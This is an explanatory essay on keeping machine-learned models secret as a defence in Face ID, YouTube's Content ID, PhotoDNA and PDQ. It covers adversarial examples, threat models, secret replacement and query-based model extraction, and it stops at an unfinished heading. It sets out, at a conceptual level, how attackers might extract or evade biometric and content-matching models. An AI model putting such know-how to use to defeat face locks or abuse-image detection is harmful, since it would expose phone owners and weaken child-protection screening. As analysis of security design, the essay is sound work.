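# Keeping the model secret as a defence: face recognition, content matching and when it works

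## What model secrecy is and what makes a good secret

Model secrecy means keeping a machine-learned model's parameters from outsiders as part of a system's defence. Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID both use models whose parameters are meant to be secret. Face ID unlocks a phone when its owner looks at it, and Content ID compares uploaded videos with material that rights holders have registered.

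Someone who has a copy of a model can usually work out how to fool it, and researchers have found it hard to build models that resist, so hiding the model is an obvious defence to try. Security engineers have distrusted defences of this kind since the nineteenth century, yet they rely every day on secrets such as passwords and cryptographic keys. How well hiding a model works therefore depends largely on what sort of secret the model is.

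### One formula for faces and for songs

Face unlocking and content matching rest on the same operation. A model, written f, turns an input x (a photo of a face, a few seconds of a song) into a list of numbers. The system holds a stored record r, which f computed earlier from the enrolled face or the registered song. It declares a match when

‖f(x) − r‖ ≤ τ

where the bars stand for the distance between the two lists and τ is a threshold that the designer sets.

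*Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this form of the formula for faces. The two models it tested, FaceNet and InsightFace, turn each photo into a list of 512 numbers. The stored list is called a *template*. The distance threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.2967 for FaceNet and 0.4146 for InsightFace.

The formula is older for music. *A Highly Robust Audio Fingerprinting System* (Haitsma and Kalker, 2002) describes a function that computes 32 bits for every 11.6 milliseconds of sound. A block of 256 such pieces covers about three seconds and holds 8,192 bits, and the distance between two blocks is the number of bits that differ. Engineers call such a record a *fingerprint* or *perceptual hash*. Haitsma and Kalker designed their function by hand rather than learning it from data, but a system that trains f can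 keep the rest of the scheme.

The threshold is needed because exact comparison would fail. A CD track and its MP3 copy sound alike but differ in most of their data. An ordinary cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely when a single bit of the file changes, would not show that they are related. Haitsma and Kalker point out that no function could give identical codes to everything that sounds alike, because X may resemble Y and Y may resemble Z while X and Z sound different. So f has to give similar items similar outputs, and someone has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as a match.

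That decision can go wrong in two ways. In *evasion*, an input that should match lands farther than τ from the record. In a *false match*, an input that should not match lands within τ. Raising τ makes evasion harder and false matches more common, and lowering it does the reverse.

In face unlocking, a false match is the more serious error because it lets a stranger into the phone, whereas an owner who is wrongly rejected can type a passcode. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tightened the false match rate in its guidance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. In tests by Wang and colleagues, FaceNet's equal error rate, the rate at the setting where both errors are equally common, was 1.20%, or about 1 false match in 83. To meet the NIST rate, a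 phone maker using that model would have to make the threshold much stricter and accept that it would reject more owners.

People with a motive to attack a content matching system mostly want it to miss a match, not to make a false one. Haitsma and Kalker recount that Napster, the file-sharing service, installed a filter in March 2001 that blocked copyrighted songs by file name, and users began to misspell the names on purpose. False matches still matter because they put a claim on an innocent person's upload, but fewer people gain by causing them.

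The two jobs also differ in difficulty. To force a false match, an attacker must reach a small region around one particular record, but to evade a match, they can leave that region in any direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that forcing an image classifier to give one chosen wrong answer is strictly harder than forcing it to give any wrong answer, so it is harder for the defender to prevent all wrong answers than to prevent a chosen one. By that reasoning, a content matcher is harder to defend than a face lock, even before considering secrecy.

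### Weights and adversarial examples

A false match rate measures how often strangers match by chance. A deliberate attacker can do much better than chance because of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts until f puts photos of one person close together and photos of different people far apart. The *architecture* is the layout of the calculation that uses the weights. Designers often publish the architecture or borrow a published one, so in practice the weights are the part worth hiding.

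An attacker who has the weights can calculate, for every pixel of an image, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the distance to a record. The full set of these slopes is called the gradient. Changing the image in many small steps along the gradient produces an *adversarial example*, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues define in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) as an input specifically designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. Most research also limits the size of the change by requiring D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures how far the altered input x′ is from the original x. A common choice of ε lets each pixel change by at most 0.031 of its range, or 8 brightness levels out of 256, so the two images look the same to a person.

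This limit is a research convention, and real attackers don't have to respect it. Carlini and colleagues note that altered malware only has to keep working as malware. Likewise, a pirated film only has to remain worth watching, and nobody inspects the picture a phone's camera takes of a face.

Attempts to build models that withstand such attacks have a poor record. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of 2018, all of which claimed to hold against an attacker with full access. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, on purpose or by accident, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one in part. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that the widely used algorithms still have no security proofs like those in cryptography, and that designers tend to adopt protections because they appear to work in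 practice.

Hiding a model's weights prevents an attacker from using them to calculate an adversarial example directly. The main alternatives are to make the example on a similar model (a transfer attack) or to learn from the hidden system's answers to many inputs (a query attack).

### What the attacker knows

Whether a defence holds depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. NIST defines a *white-box* attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a *black-box* attacker as one with little or none, who may still be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. *Gray-box* attackers fall in between.

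Papers use the term "gray-box" for very different attackers. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), one gray-box attacker knows the architecture and the defence but has none of the weights. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting* (2018), the gray-box attacker has all the weights and lacks only a separate secret value. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) uses the term only for an attacker who has the weights of some layers but not others. *DAFAR* (2021) applies it to an attacker who knows the model but is unaware that any defence is running. Two years earlier, Carlini and colleagues had dismissed that assumption as a bare minimum with no justification for study.

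Wang and colleagues report that their attack on face recognition succeeded up to 98.74% of the time in a "gray-box" setting, where the attacker has the whole model and lacks only the victim's stored template. The attack starts from another photo of the victim, perhaps one from the internet. If that photo would itself unlock the system, it lies within the matching threshold τ of the template. Using the weights, the attacker alters a different face until it lies within a very small distance ℓ of the photo. The altered face is then at most ℓ + τ from the template, which is barely over the threshold in the worst case and usually under it. Earlier methods stopped as soon as the altered face matched the photo, which could leave it as much as 2τ from the template, and they succeeded only 17.28% of the time in the comparison that Wang and colleagues highlight. Hiding the templates therefore protects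 little once the attacker has the model, but the experiment doesn't test an attacker who lacks the weights, so it isn't evidence against keeping the model secret.

Athalye and colleagues listed what a defender might hide rather than redefining the terms again. The list covers the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data and any randomness the system uses when it runs. Where the weights are secret, it also covers whether the attacker may submit inputs and what the system returns (a full set of scores or just the top answer). They also said that a convincing defence should assume an attacker who at least knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can submit inputs.

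From here on, *gray-box* means that the attacker knows the design and can submit inputs but doesn't have the weights. *White-box* means that the attacker knows everything, and *black-box* means that the attacker knows only the system's answers. Model secrecy has to work against a gray-box attacker, because a defence that also needs the design to stay hidden has more secrets that could leak.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the charge of obscurity

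The objection to relying on hidden designs goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) sets them out. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it, an idea Claude Shannon later put as "the enemy knows the system". The third asks, among other things, for keys that are easy to change. Petitcolas concludes from these two requirements that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

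Computer scientists took up the idea as "open design", one of the principles in Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. In a passage that Shostack reprints in *Friday Star Wars*, Saltzer and Schroeder argue that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and never on attackers' ignorance. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it. People call the opposite practice "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism.

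Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They point out that a defence which withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the converse does not hold. A system that depends on the attacker not knowing the model may have no protection once the attacker learns it.

A company that hides its model's weights does not automatically violate Kerckhoffs's principle. Under the principle, designers should plan as if the method were public, but they don't have to publish it, as Petitcolas notes on his website. The principle also allows some secrets, such as passwords and keys. The standard reason, given in the UT Dallas course slides *Design Principles*, is that these are data, not algorithms.

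Weights fit the distinction between algorithm and key badly. They are data, stored as a file of numbers, so one could treat them as the key to a published architecture. *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (2022) reasons similarly about self-driving cars, whose maker could publish the design freely as long as certain designated information stayed private. But the weights also determine how the model responds to every input, and so fill most of the role that an algorithm has in ordinary software. Calling them data therefore does not settle whether they can serve as a key.

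### Two tests for a secret

Carlini and colleagues offer something more useful than the label. They accept that a defender may hold a small amount of information secret, provided the defender can justify it, and they name two properties that such a secret should generally have:

- It must be easy to replace. If it leaks, an efficient procedure must exist for generating a new one.
- It must be impossible to extract. An attacker who can submit inputs should learn nothing about it from the answers.

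Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector v, a list of random numbers that the system adds to the model's output each time. The attacker sees f(x) + v. Under Kerckhoffs's principle the attacker also knows f, and so can recover v from one input by calculating f(x) and subtracting it from the output. The vector is easy to replace, since the defender can draw a new one in an instant, but the attacker needs only one more input to find the new one.

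A secret is better if the system draws a new random value for every input, because learning one value doesn't help an attacker against the next. The defender can then publish how the values are drawn. But a good secret does not guarantee a good defence. For example, Athalye and colleagues broke a system that randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. They optimised their adversarial examples to work on average over the possible resizings, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to zero, from the 32.8% that its developers had reported.

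A password passes both tests, with help from the system around it. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its identity guideline of July 2025, requires services to force a change when there is evidence of compromise. The new password need not resemble the old one, and only one account is affected. A wrong guess gives the attacker some information, because it rules out that guess, so the demand that an attacker learn nothing has to mean nothing that helps appreciably. For a six-digit code, each wrong guess rules out one possibility in a million, and NIST requires a cap on failed attempts for codes that short. A 112-bit cryptographic key, the minimum NIST sets for devices that generate one-time codes, has about 5 × 10³³ possible values. In both cases, the attacker can't tell whether a wrong guess was close.

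A trained model is harder to replace than a password. Someone has to train a new one, and the stored records then stop working, because each r was computed with the old f and distances between old and new lists are meaningless. A content matcher would have to recompute the fingerprints of its whole library, and a face lock would need its users to enrol again unless it had kept their pictures. A large company may be able to do all this. But the new model, unlike a new password, may be too similar to the one it replaces. It has learned the same task, perhaps from the same data, so an adversarial example that fooled the old model may fool it too.

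A leak does more harm when many customers share the same model. *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019) describes an attacker who buys or downloads the same face recognition software as the target and extracts the model from it. Engineers in the field told its authors that ten companies supplied over 80% of mainstream face recognition systems. The figure is hearsay and several years old, but if it is roughly right, a single leaked model could expose many unrelated customers.

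Extraction is hard to prevent because a matcher's f must keep similar inputs close together, or it would fail to recognise an owner with a new haircut or a song in a new file format. An attacker who changes an input slightly and sees the answer change therefore learns something about where the boundary lies, and learns more if the system returns its distance score rather than only yes or no. Passwords don't have this problem because checking them requires only an exact comparison, so a service can store a scrambled version that hides how close a guess came.

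A defence can keep something other than the model's weights secret. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting* assumes that the attacker has a copy of the classifier. Its defence relies instead on a separate set of secret values, which the paper compares to a key or password. The paper claims that guarding these values ensures robustness. That claim calls for caution, because Carlini and colleagues found that most proposed defences prove to be broken when examined.

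They set their two tests as a standard for research papers, and say that a defence meant to protect one particular spam filter from real attackers who have no direct access to its model needs a very different evaluation. A secret that leaks slowly might be enough for a product if its maker replaces the model faster than attackers can learn it. How slowly it must leak depends on how many inputs an attacker can submit and how much each answer reveals. A phone that stops accepting faces after a few failures allows fewer attempts than a website that checks every uploaded video.

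## What the companies say they hide and protect

How many attempts an attacker gets, and how much each one reveals, depends on the product built around the model. Four systems cover most of the range. Apple's Face ID runs on the user's phone, and YouTube's Content ID runs on the company's servers. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft licenses to other companies, finds copies of known images of child sexual abuse. PDQ does a similar job, and Meta has published it for anyone to use. The operators' documents are good evidence of what they have promised and how they mean a system to work, but weaker evidence of how well it withstands attack, because outsiders can check only some of the claims.

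### A Face ID unlock, step by step

Apple (2026) describes Face ID in the January edition of its guide *Apple Platform Security*. According to TidBITS's *What’s New in Apple’s Platform Security Guide*, the March edition changed only a passage about a Mac's camera light.

Unlocking begins when the user raises the phone or taps its screen. Apple's TrueDepth front camera system looks for a face, then checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the device. Users can turn off this attention check, and it turns off automatically when VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader for blind people, is running. The check is required to unlock the phone while wearing a mask.

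The camera then projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) gave the number as over 30,000 for the iPhone X, the first phone with Face ID. The phone uses the pattern of dots to work out a depth map, a record of how far away each part of the face is. It also takes a flat infrared image. A printed photo might reproduce the flat image, but not the depth of a face.

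The camera captures a sequence of flat images and depth maps, signs it digitally and sends it to the *Secure Enclave*, a part of the chip isolated from the main processor so that other software cannot read what it holds. To counter fakes, Apple also has the camera randomise the order of the captures and project a random dot pattern specific to that device. The guide doesn't explain how each measure helps, but the reasons are fairly clear. The signature lets the enclave reject pictures that did not come from the phone's own camera, which makes it harder to bypass the camera and feed in false data, an attack called *injection*. A recording of an earlier unlock would probably have its frames in the wrong order, and a recording from another phone would show the wrong dots.

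Next, the matching network turns the captures into what Apple calls a mathematical representation, the f(x) of the matching formula, and compares it with the stored template. This happens in the Secure Neural Engine, the hardware that runs neural networks for the enclave. In chips from the A11 to the A13, this hardware was part of the enclave. Since the A14, it has been a secure mode of the phone's ordinary neural processor, which also does work for the main processor. A hardware controller resets the neural processor whenever it switches between work for the enclave and work for the main processor, and a separate encryption key and memory range keep their data apart.

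Apple uses another neural network, trained to spot photos and masks, to guard against spoofing, and it also uses neural networks for the attention check. A false input must therefore land within τ of the template, pass the anti-spoofing network as a live face and, unless the user has turned it off, pass the attention check. An attacker who had only the matching network's weights would still have to guess how the other checks work.

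While the phone is locked, the keys to the user's most protected files are encrypted with another key, which the Face ID subsystem inside the enclave holds and releases when a face matches. Malicious software on the main processor would therefore achieve little by faking a match, because it would still lack that key. Apps that use Face ID receive only a success or failure result.

The phone requires the passcode after five failed face matches, a restart, 48 hours without an unlock or a remote lock command. A thief with a stolen phone therefore gets at most five attempts at face recognition, and each reveals only whether the face matched. Passcode guesses are also limited. On recent iPhones, a separate storage chip counts them and erases the protected data if they exceed the limit, which Apple gives as ten.

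The limit of five failed attempts applies to each phone, however. An attacker who buys a phone knows its passcode and can enter it after every fifth failure to keep testing. Apple's account suggests that all phones of a given type run the same matching network, though it doesn't say so outright. If they do, the limit protects the owner of a stolen phone much better than it protects the model.

### The stated odds

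Apple says the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID is less than 1 in 1,000,000, even if the user has allowed unlocking with a mask. The chance rises to as much as 1 in 500,000 if the user registers a second appearance, because a stranger could then match either one. Apple's figure for Touch ID, its fingerprint sensor, is 1 in 50,000, or up to 1 in 10,000 with five fingers registered. NIST's guidance asks for 1 in 10,000, so Apple's stated rate for Face ID is at least 50 times lower, even with two appearances.

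Five attempts improve a stranger's chances somewhat. If five random people each tried once, the chance that any of them got in would be at most

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)⁵ ≈ 1/200,000

or about 1 in 100,000 with two appearances. One person trying five times would do worse than this, because a face that has just failed will probably fail again.

A false match is also more likely with twins and siblings who look like the user, and with children under 13, whose distinct facial features may not have fully developed. Allowing masks raises the chance further in both cases. Apple gives no number for either case and recommends a passcode to anyone who is concerned. It also doesn't describe the test behind its main figure, which has hardly changed since 2017, when Apple stated it as approximately 1 in 1,000,000.

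All these figures concern random people, not someone who has made a mask of the owner or calculated an image from the model's weights.

### A promise for templates but not for weights

Apple says the phone encrypts Face ID data, including the templates, so that only the Secure Enclave can use it. Apple also says the data never leaves the device, and is neither sent to Apple nor included in device backups.

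The hardware supports this promise. During manufacture, the enclave in each chip generates a random key that Apple says neither it nor its suppliers can obtain. The enclave uses this key to protect the Face ID data, so a template copied from one phone is useless on another. Resetting Face ID or removing a face also revokes the old data, so nobody can restore a copy saved beforehand. Carlini and colleagues set two tests for a secret. A template does reasonably well on one of them, replacement, because the owner can delete it and make another in a minute, although the new one will describe the same face.

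In its chapter on hardware and biometrics, Apple explains where the matching networks run and that it developed them itself using over a billion images, including infrared and depth images from studies with consenting participants. The chapter contains no comparable promise to keep the networks' weights secret.

Some of the enclave's general protections would cover the weights anyway. The enclave encrypts its working memory with a new key each time it starts, so programs outside it can read only scrambled data. But the weights must also reach the phone and stay there while it is switched off. The enclave's signature checks at start-up don't keep the weights secret during those stages, because they only show that nobody has altered its software, and someone can read a file without altering it.

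The weights are harder to protect than a template because Apple sends the same network to every phone of a certain type, and every such phone has to be able to open it. A template belongs to one person, so the phone can encrypt it under a key that exists in a single chip. Apple's chips also contain a hardware key that all devices with the same chip model share. If Apple protected the weights with such a key, a successful attack on one phone could expose the model used on all the others. The guide doesn't specify which key, if any, Apple uses for the weights.

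Wang and colleagues' attack needed the model but not the template. This suggests that a promise to keep the model secret, which Apple does not make, would matter more for false matches than its promise to keep templates on the phone. Keeping templates there is still worthwhile for privacy, because Apple never builds a central collection of customers' faces that someone could steal. How well this defends against a calculated false match depends heavily on the attacker not having the model's weights. Apple does not claim that Face ID needs the weights to stay secret, or that it would be safe if they were known.

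### Enrolment images and the cost of a new network

If the Face ID weights did leak, Apple could train a new network, but the templates already on people's phones would not work with it. Apple once had a solution, described in a paper it published when it announced the iPhone X in September 2017. The phone would store the pictures taken at enrolment. After an update, it could "automatically run stored enrollment images through the updated neural network" (quoted in Help Net Security's *How Apple’s Face ID works, learns, and protects*), so the owner would not have to enrol again. AppleInsider's *Apple publishes white paper explaining usage and security of iPhone X Face ID* also reported that the phone would keep infrared images in the enclave beside the templates.

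The arrangement disappeared from Apple's documents within about two months. Apple wrote in the November 2017 edition of the paper that the phone discards face images as soon as it has computed the template, both at enrolment and at each unlock. The 2026 guide keeps the same rule. The November edition doesn't give a reason for the change, but discarding the images has an obvious privacy benefit, because a stolen picture of a face works with any face recognition system, while a stolen template is useful mainly with the network that produced it.

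The drawback is that Apple can no longer replace the network unnoticed using the method it first described. It has at least three other options but hasn't said which it would choose.

The simplest option would be to ask everyone to enrol their faces again. Until they did, they would use their passcodes, which every Face ID user must have. This would annoy many people, but it would immediately stop the old network from unlocking phones.

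Another option is to run the old and new networks side by side temporarily. Apple already has phones refresh their templates during ordinary use. After a successful match, the phone may keep the newly computed representation for a limited number of further matches. After a near miss followed at once by the correct passcode, it captures the face again and adds the result to the enrolled data. An update could use the same moments to build a template for the new network without owners noticing. However, the phone would still rely on the old network to unlock during the changeover, so anyone who could fool that network could still open the phone and might get a false face into the new template.

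Apple could also train the new network to produce numbers that remain comparable with the old templates, which would avoid both the changeover and the new enrolment. But the more closely the new network matches the old one, the more likely it is that adversarial examples made for the old one will still work.

Apple can change how matching works on phones it has already sold. Its iOS 15.4 software update added unlocking with a mask, including on the older iPhone 12. The hard part of replacing a leaked network would be the templates, but each phone holds only its own user's.

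### What YouTube tells the two sides

Content ID has no backup passcode and processes far more inputs. To use it, a company must own exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that people frequently upload to YouTube. According to YouTube's *What is a reference?*, an approved rights holder delivers a copy of the video or audio, called a *reference*, and the system computes a fingerprint from it. YouTube recommends full-length files over clips because they produce more matches.

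YouTube then compares every new upload with the references. If it finds a match, it places a claim on the video and applies the rights holder's choice before the video goes public, according to YouTube's *Using Content ID*. The rights holder can block the video, run advertisements on it and take the revenue, or only track its viewing figures. YouTube also runs what it calls a legacy scan for matches among videos uploaded before the reference arrived, starting with recent and popular ones.

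Rights holders control part of the decision. YouTube's *Best practices for references* lists the settings they can choose, such as how long the matching passage must be, what share of the upload or of the reference it must cover, and whether the sound, the picture or both must match. Rights holders can also send doubtful cases to a person for review. These settings determine what happens once passages have matched, and they don't include the threshold τ. YouTube also bars karaoke recordings, remasters and certain remixes as references, because they sound too much like other recordings and would cause trouble at any threshold.

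According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, YouTube emails the uploader about a claim, and its website shows who made the claim and what content it covers. YouTube may also offer to cut out the claimed segment or mute the song, so the uploader can find out which part of the video matched. The page doesn't list a similarity score among these details. Even so, the uploader learns much more than the yes or no that an iPhone gives, and can learn it before anyone else has seen the video.

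A failed attempt also has few consequences for the uploader. A claim usually has no effect on the uploader's channel, and it doesn't count as a copyright strike, the formal penalty that YouTube applies to accounts. An uploader who thinks the claim is wrong can dispute it, and the claimant then has 30 days to respond, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*. A strike follows only if the claimant files a valid legal request to remove the video. YouTube penalises repeated or malicious abuse of disputes, but someone testing altered copies doesn't need to dispute the claim.

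The rules are stricter for rights holders than for uploaders. A rights holder who repeatedly makes wrong claims can lose access to the system, according to YouTube's *How Content ID works*. This penalty matters because approved partners see match results across the whole site and can add their own references, so a dishonest partner could study the system more easily than an ordinary uploader could.

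YouTube's help pages describe what goes into Content ID and what comes out, but not how it computes a fingerprint. They also don't claim that the system depends on keeping the method secret. In a transparency report covering July to December 2023, YouTube writes that some uploaders transform their videos to get around Content ID, and that its matching must "continually adapt" without sweeping in works that are merely similar. This statement describes the trade-off in setting τ and shows that YouTube expects to keep revising the matching function.

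The same report lists 1,008,498,132 automatic claims in those six months and 3,723,117 claims that rights holders made by hand, or 0.37% of the total. Copies that nobody finds draw no claims, so this share doesn't show how many copies Content ID misses. Uploaders disputed 0.42% of the automatic claims, or about 4.2 million. The dispute rate is also a poor measure of false matches, because some uploaders dispute valid claims and others never contest wrong ones.

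Hiding the stored fingerprints would add little to Content ID's security, because someone uploading a pirated film already has something very close to the reference, whereas someone attacking a face lock may have only a rough idea of the stored record. The uploader doesn't have the function that turns the film into a fingerprint.

### PhotoDNA's licence and PDQ's public code

PhotoDNA reduces an image to a hash and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have already identified as illegal. Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* presents the technique as a way to limit the redistribution of harmful material that neither human moderators nor artificial intelligence can contain. PhotoDNA dates from 2009, and its designers wrote its rules by hand, so it has no trained weights to hide. It is still a useful comparison because Microsoft has kept the hash function confidential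 while letting many other organisations use it.

Organisations can install PhotoDNA on their own machines or, since 2015, send images to Microsoft's cloud service for checking. When the cloud service launched, Microsoft said more than 70 companies and organisations already used PhotoDNA, including Facebook and Twitter. Microsoft has also given it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual abuse images, and to police forces, mainly through the makers of forensic tools.

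With the cloud service, Microsoft keeps the function on its own servers and controls who may query it. The *PhotoDNA Cloud Service Terms of Use* (2018) leave access to Microsoft's sole discretion. Microsoft may recheck a customer's eligibility at any time, suspend the account, slow its requests and audit its use. Customers may use the service only internally and only against child sexual abuse material, and they authorise Microsoft to report to NCMEC how many of their images matched. The *PhotoDNA FAQ* adds that an outside firm vets applicants case by case. New customers can test their software against a database of harmless images.

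These terms protect a cloud service roughly as the limit of five attempts protects a phone. They restrict who sees the function's answers and make misuse easier to notice, but they don't make the function harder to learn from those answers. The installed version has no such protection, since the function runs on the licensee's own computers and its secrecy depends on the licence and on each licensee's care. According to *“Lỗ hổng” trong hệ thống phát hiện ảnh lạm dụng trẻ em trực tuyến* in VietnamPlus, researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven reported in 2026 that they had reconstructed how PhotoDNA works.

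The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC) puts the likelihood of a PhotoDNA false positive at 1 in 10 billion, far lower than Apple's figure for Face ID. If that is the chance for one comparison, it has to be multiplied by the number of hashes on the list. With a list of one million hashes (a round number for illustration), about one in 10,000 innocent uploads would match. A phone compares a face with only one or two enrolled appearances, so its threshold can be looser. Like Apple's figure, ICMEC's covers chance matches and not deliberate attempts.

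Meta, then called Facebook, published PDQ's algorithm and code in 2019, so the function itself is not secret. PDQ computes a 256-bit hash from an image, and two images match if few enough bits of their hashes differ. A company that uses PDQ can still keep its hash list and its chosen match threshold private.

Publishing PDQ has the advantages that Saltzer and Schroeder expected of open design. Outsiders can examine it for faults, companies can exchange hashes without first licensing the function, and no leak of the method can make things worse. But publication also lets attackers compute the distance between two images on their own computers, without risking an account or being watched. They can then see how close an attempt came to matching, which a published password checker would not show.

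### New fingerprints need the originals

A company that wants to replace a fingerprint function because it has leaked or uploaders have learned to evade it faces the template problem on a much larger scale. For each registered work xᵢ, it has stored rᵢ = f(xᵢ). To use a new function g, it needs g(xᵢ), which it cannot calculate from rᵢ because f discards most of the information in the work. Microsoft presents this loss as an advantage of PhotoDNA, since nobody can recreate an image from its hash. The loss also makes it impossible to convert old hashes into new ones, so someone has to compute the new hashes from the originals.

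YouTube is well placed to change its fingerprinting function. Rights holders have already supplied full copies of their works as source files for matching, and as long as YouTube keeps them, it can run them all through a new function without asking anyone. It also has the uploaded videos, which it would need to process again to find matches among older uploads, because fingerprints from the old and new functions can't be compared. The change would mostly take computing time, and YouTube can spread the work out, for example by starting with recent and popular videos as it does in its legacy scan.

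Companies that use PhotoDNA mostly cannot change the hash function themselves. According to ICMEC, NCMEC assigns hashes to known images and shares the hashes with online services. The services do not hold the images, which the law in most countries would forbid them to collect. The few bodies that may hold the originals would therefore have to process every image again with the new function and send out new lists, and every licensee with its own installation would have to change its software to match. The cloud service makes the software change easier, because Microsoft can update it in one place, but somebody must still recompute the hashes.

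In the meantime, services would have to run both functions. An image without a new hash could be detected only by the old function, so someone who knew how to evade that function could still do so for that image. If the original image no longer existed, its entry would depend on the old function permanently. The same would be true if PDQ were replaced, but because PDQ is public and there is no secrecy to restore, the only reason to replace it would be to make the function more robust.

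The table compares the systems as their operators deploy them, with the two forms of PhotoDNA on separate lines.

| System | What the operator hides | Where the function runs | What feedback a user gets | What failed attempts cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face ID | Templates, by public promise; no such promise for the weights | On the user's phone, in the Secure Enclave and Secure Neural Engine | Success or failure only | The passcode after five failures; someone who knows it can continue |
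| Content ID | The fingerprint function and stored fingerprints | On YouTube's side | The claimant, the claimed work and the matching part; no similarity score listed | Usually nothing for the account, though the video may be blocked or lose its revenue |
| PhotoDNA, cloud service | The function and the list of hashes | On Microsoft's servers | Vetted customers learn of matches; each platform decides what to tell uploaders | Customers who misuse it risk suspension; uploaders risk a report to the authorities |
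| PhotoDNA, installed | The function, under licence; the list of hashes | On the licensee's computers | The licensee can compute hashes freely; each platform decides what to tell uploaders | Nothing for a licensee testing privately; uploaders risk a report to the authorities |
| PDQ | Only each company's list of hashes and, if it wishes, its threshold | On any computer | Anyone can compute the exact distance between two images | Nothing in private; on a platform, whatever penalty it sets |

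## What theory says about how long a model stays hidden

A limit on failed attempts protects a hidden model only if a few answers reveal little about it. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer carries at most one *bit*, the information in a fair coin toss, so k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities. Five answers can separate up to 32 candidate models, and 20 can separate up to about a million.

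An answer carries a full bit only if yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If the chance of a yes is p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Apple says that a random face will match in Face ID at most one time in a million. At that rate, showing the phone a random face yields about 0.00002 bits of information, so an attacker would need about 47,000 random faces to gain a single bit. An attacker learns much faster from inputs near the boundary between match and no match, where the outcome is in doubt.

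Scores can reveal more per answer. A distance between 0 and 1 reported to three decimal places can take about 1,000 values, so it can carry up to 10 bits.

### A hidden rule with 128 inputs

A model much simpler than a neural network shows how these bits add up. Suppose each input is a list of 128 numbers, and the model computes

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂₈x₁₂₈ + b

It accepts the input if s(x) is zero or more. The attacker knows this design but not the 128 weights or the constant b.

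If the system returns the score s, the attacker can submit a list of zeros to get b. Setting x₁ to 1 and leaving the rest at zero returns w₁ + b, and subtracting b gives w₁. Repeating this for each of the other inputs recovers the whole model exactly, using 129 queries in total.

If the system returns only yes or no, the attacker has to find the boundary where s(x) = 0. Multiplying all the weights and b by the same positive number doesn't change any answer, so there are effectively 128 unknowns, and 128 well-spread boundary points determine them. To find one point, the attacker takes an accepted input and a rejected input, tests the input halfway between them, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. Twenty steps of this *bisection* shrink the gap to about a millionth of its original size. Finding all 128 points therefore takes 128 × 20 = 2,560 answers.

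This matches the ceiling of one bit per answer, since 2,560 bits are just enough to write down 128 numbers with 20 binary digits each. The result is an approximation, and halving its error takes another 128 answers. Withholding the score makes the attack about 20 times longer, which is useful if something else stops the attacker before it is finished.

### Attempt limits and practice devices

An attempt limit can do that. A thief who gets five attempts, as with Face ID, receives only five of the 2,560 answers, or 0.2%. In the linear example, five answers would locate one boundary point to within 1/32 of the starting gap, with 127 points still to find.

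The limit is much weaker against an attacker who practises on their own phone and enters its passcode after every fifth failure. At five answers a round, 2,560 answers take 512 rounds. If each round took a minute, the attacker would finish in about eight and a half hours, or in under an hour with ten phones. If the victim's phone held the same model, the attacker could then use what they had learned and might need only one attempt on that phone.

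*On security threats for robust perceptual hashing* (Koval, Voloshynovskiy and colleagues, 2009) lists access to the identification device or service among the means an attacker may have. It also describes a "sensitivity attack", in which the attacker can obtain the hash of any content they choose.

Practice doesn't reveal the victim's template, so the attacker would still need something that resembles the victim, such as a photo. On a real phone, every input must also pass through the camera and the anti-spoofing checks, so the figure of eight and a half hours applies only to the linear example and is not an estimate for Face ID.

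A company could make an attacker's practice less useful by giving each device a different model or adding a different secret to each one. If the model runs on a server, the company can instead count queries across all its users, although an attacker may spread them over many accounts.

### Why real networks are different

In a neural network, unlike in a linear model, the effect of brightening one pixel depends on the rest of the picture, so a few boundary points no longer determine the whole boundary. Networks also have far more unknowns. Ten million weights stored as 20 binary digits each make 200 million digits. An attacker who knew nothing about them in advance would need at least 200 million yes-or-no answers to recover every digit. At five answers a minute, that would take 76 years on one phone.

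Most attackers don't need every digit, however. Very close to a given input, many networks behave almost like a linear model, and an attacker can estimate the slopes there without knowing what the network does elsewhere. For a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, the method from the linear example takes 10,001 score queries, one for the original picture and one for each pixel. The estimate becomes less accurate as the attacker moves away from that picture, so they may have to repeat the measurement.

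The number of answers an attacker needs to recover a network is therefore a poor guide to the number needed to fool it. Theorists have studied the two problems separately, and work on recovering secrets began with keys much smaller than a network.

### How many hashes reveal a fixed key

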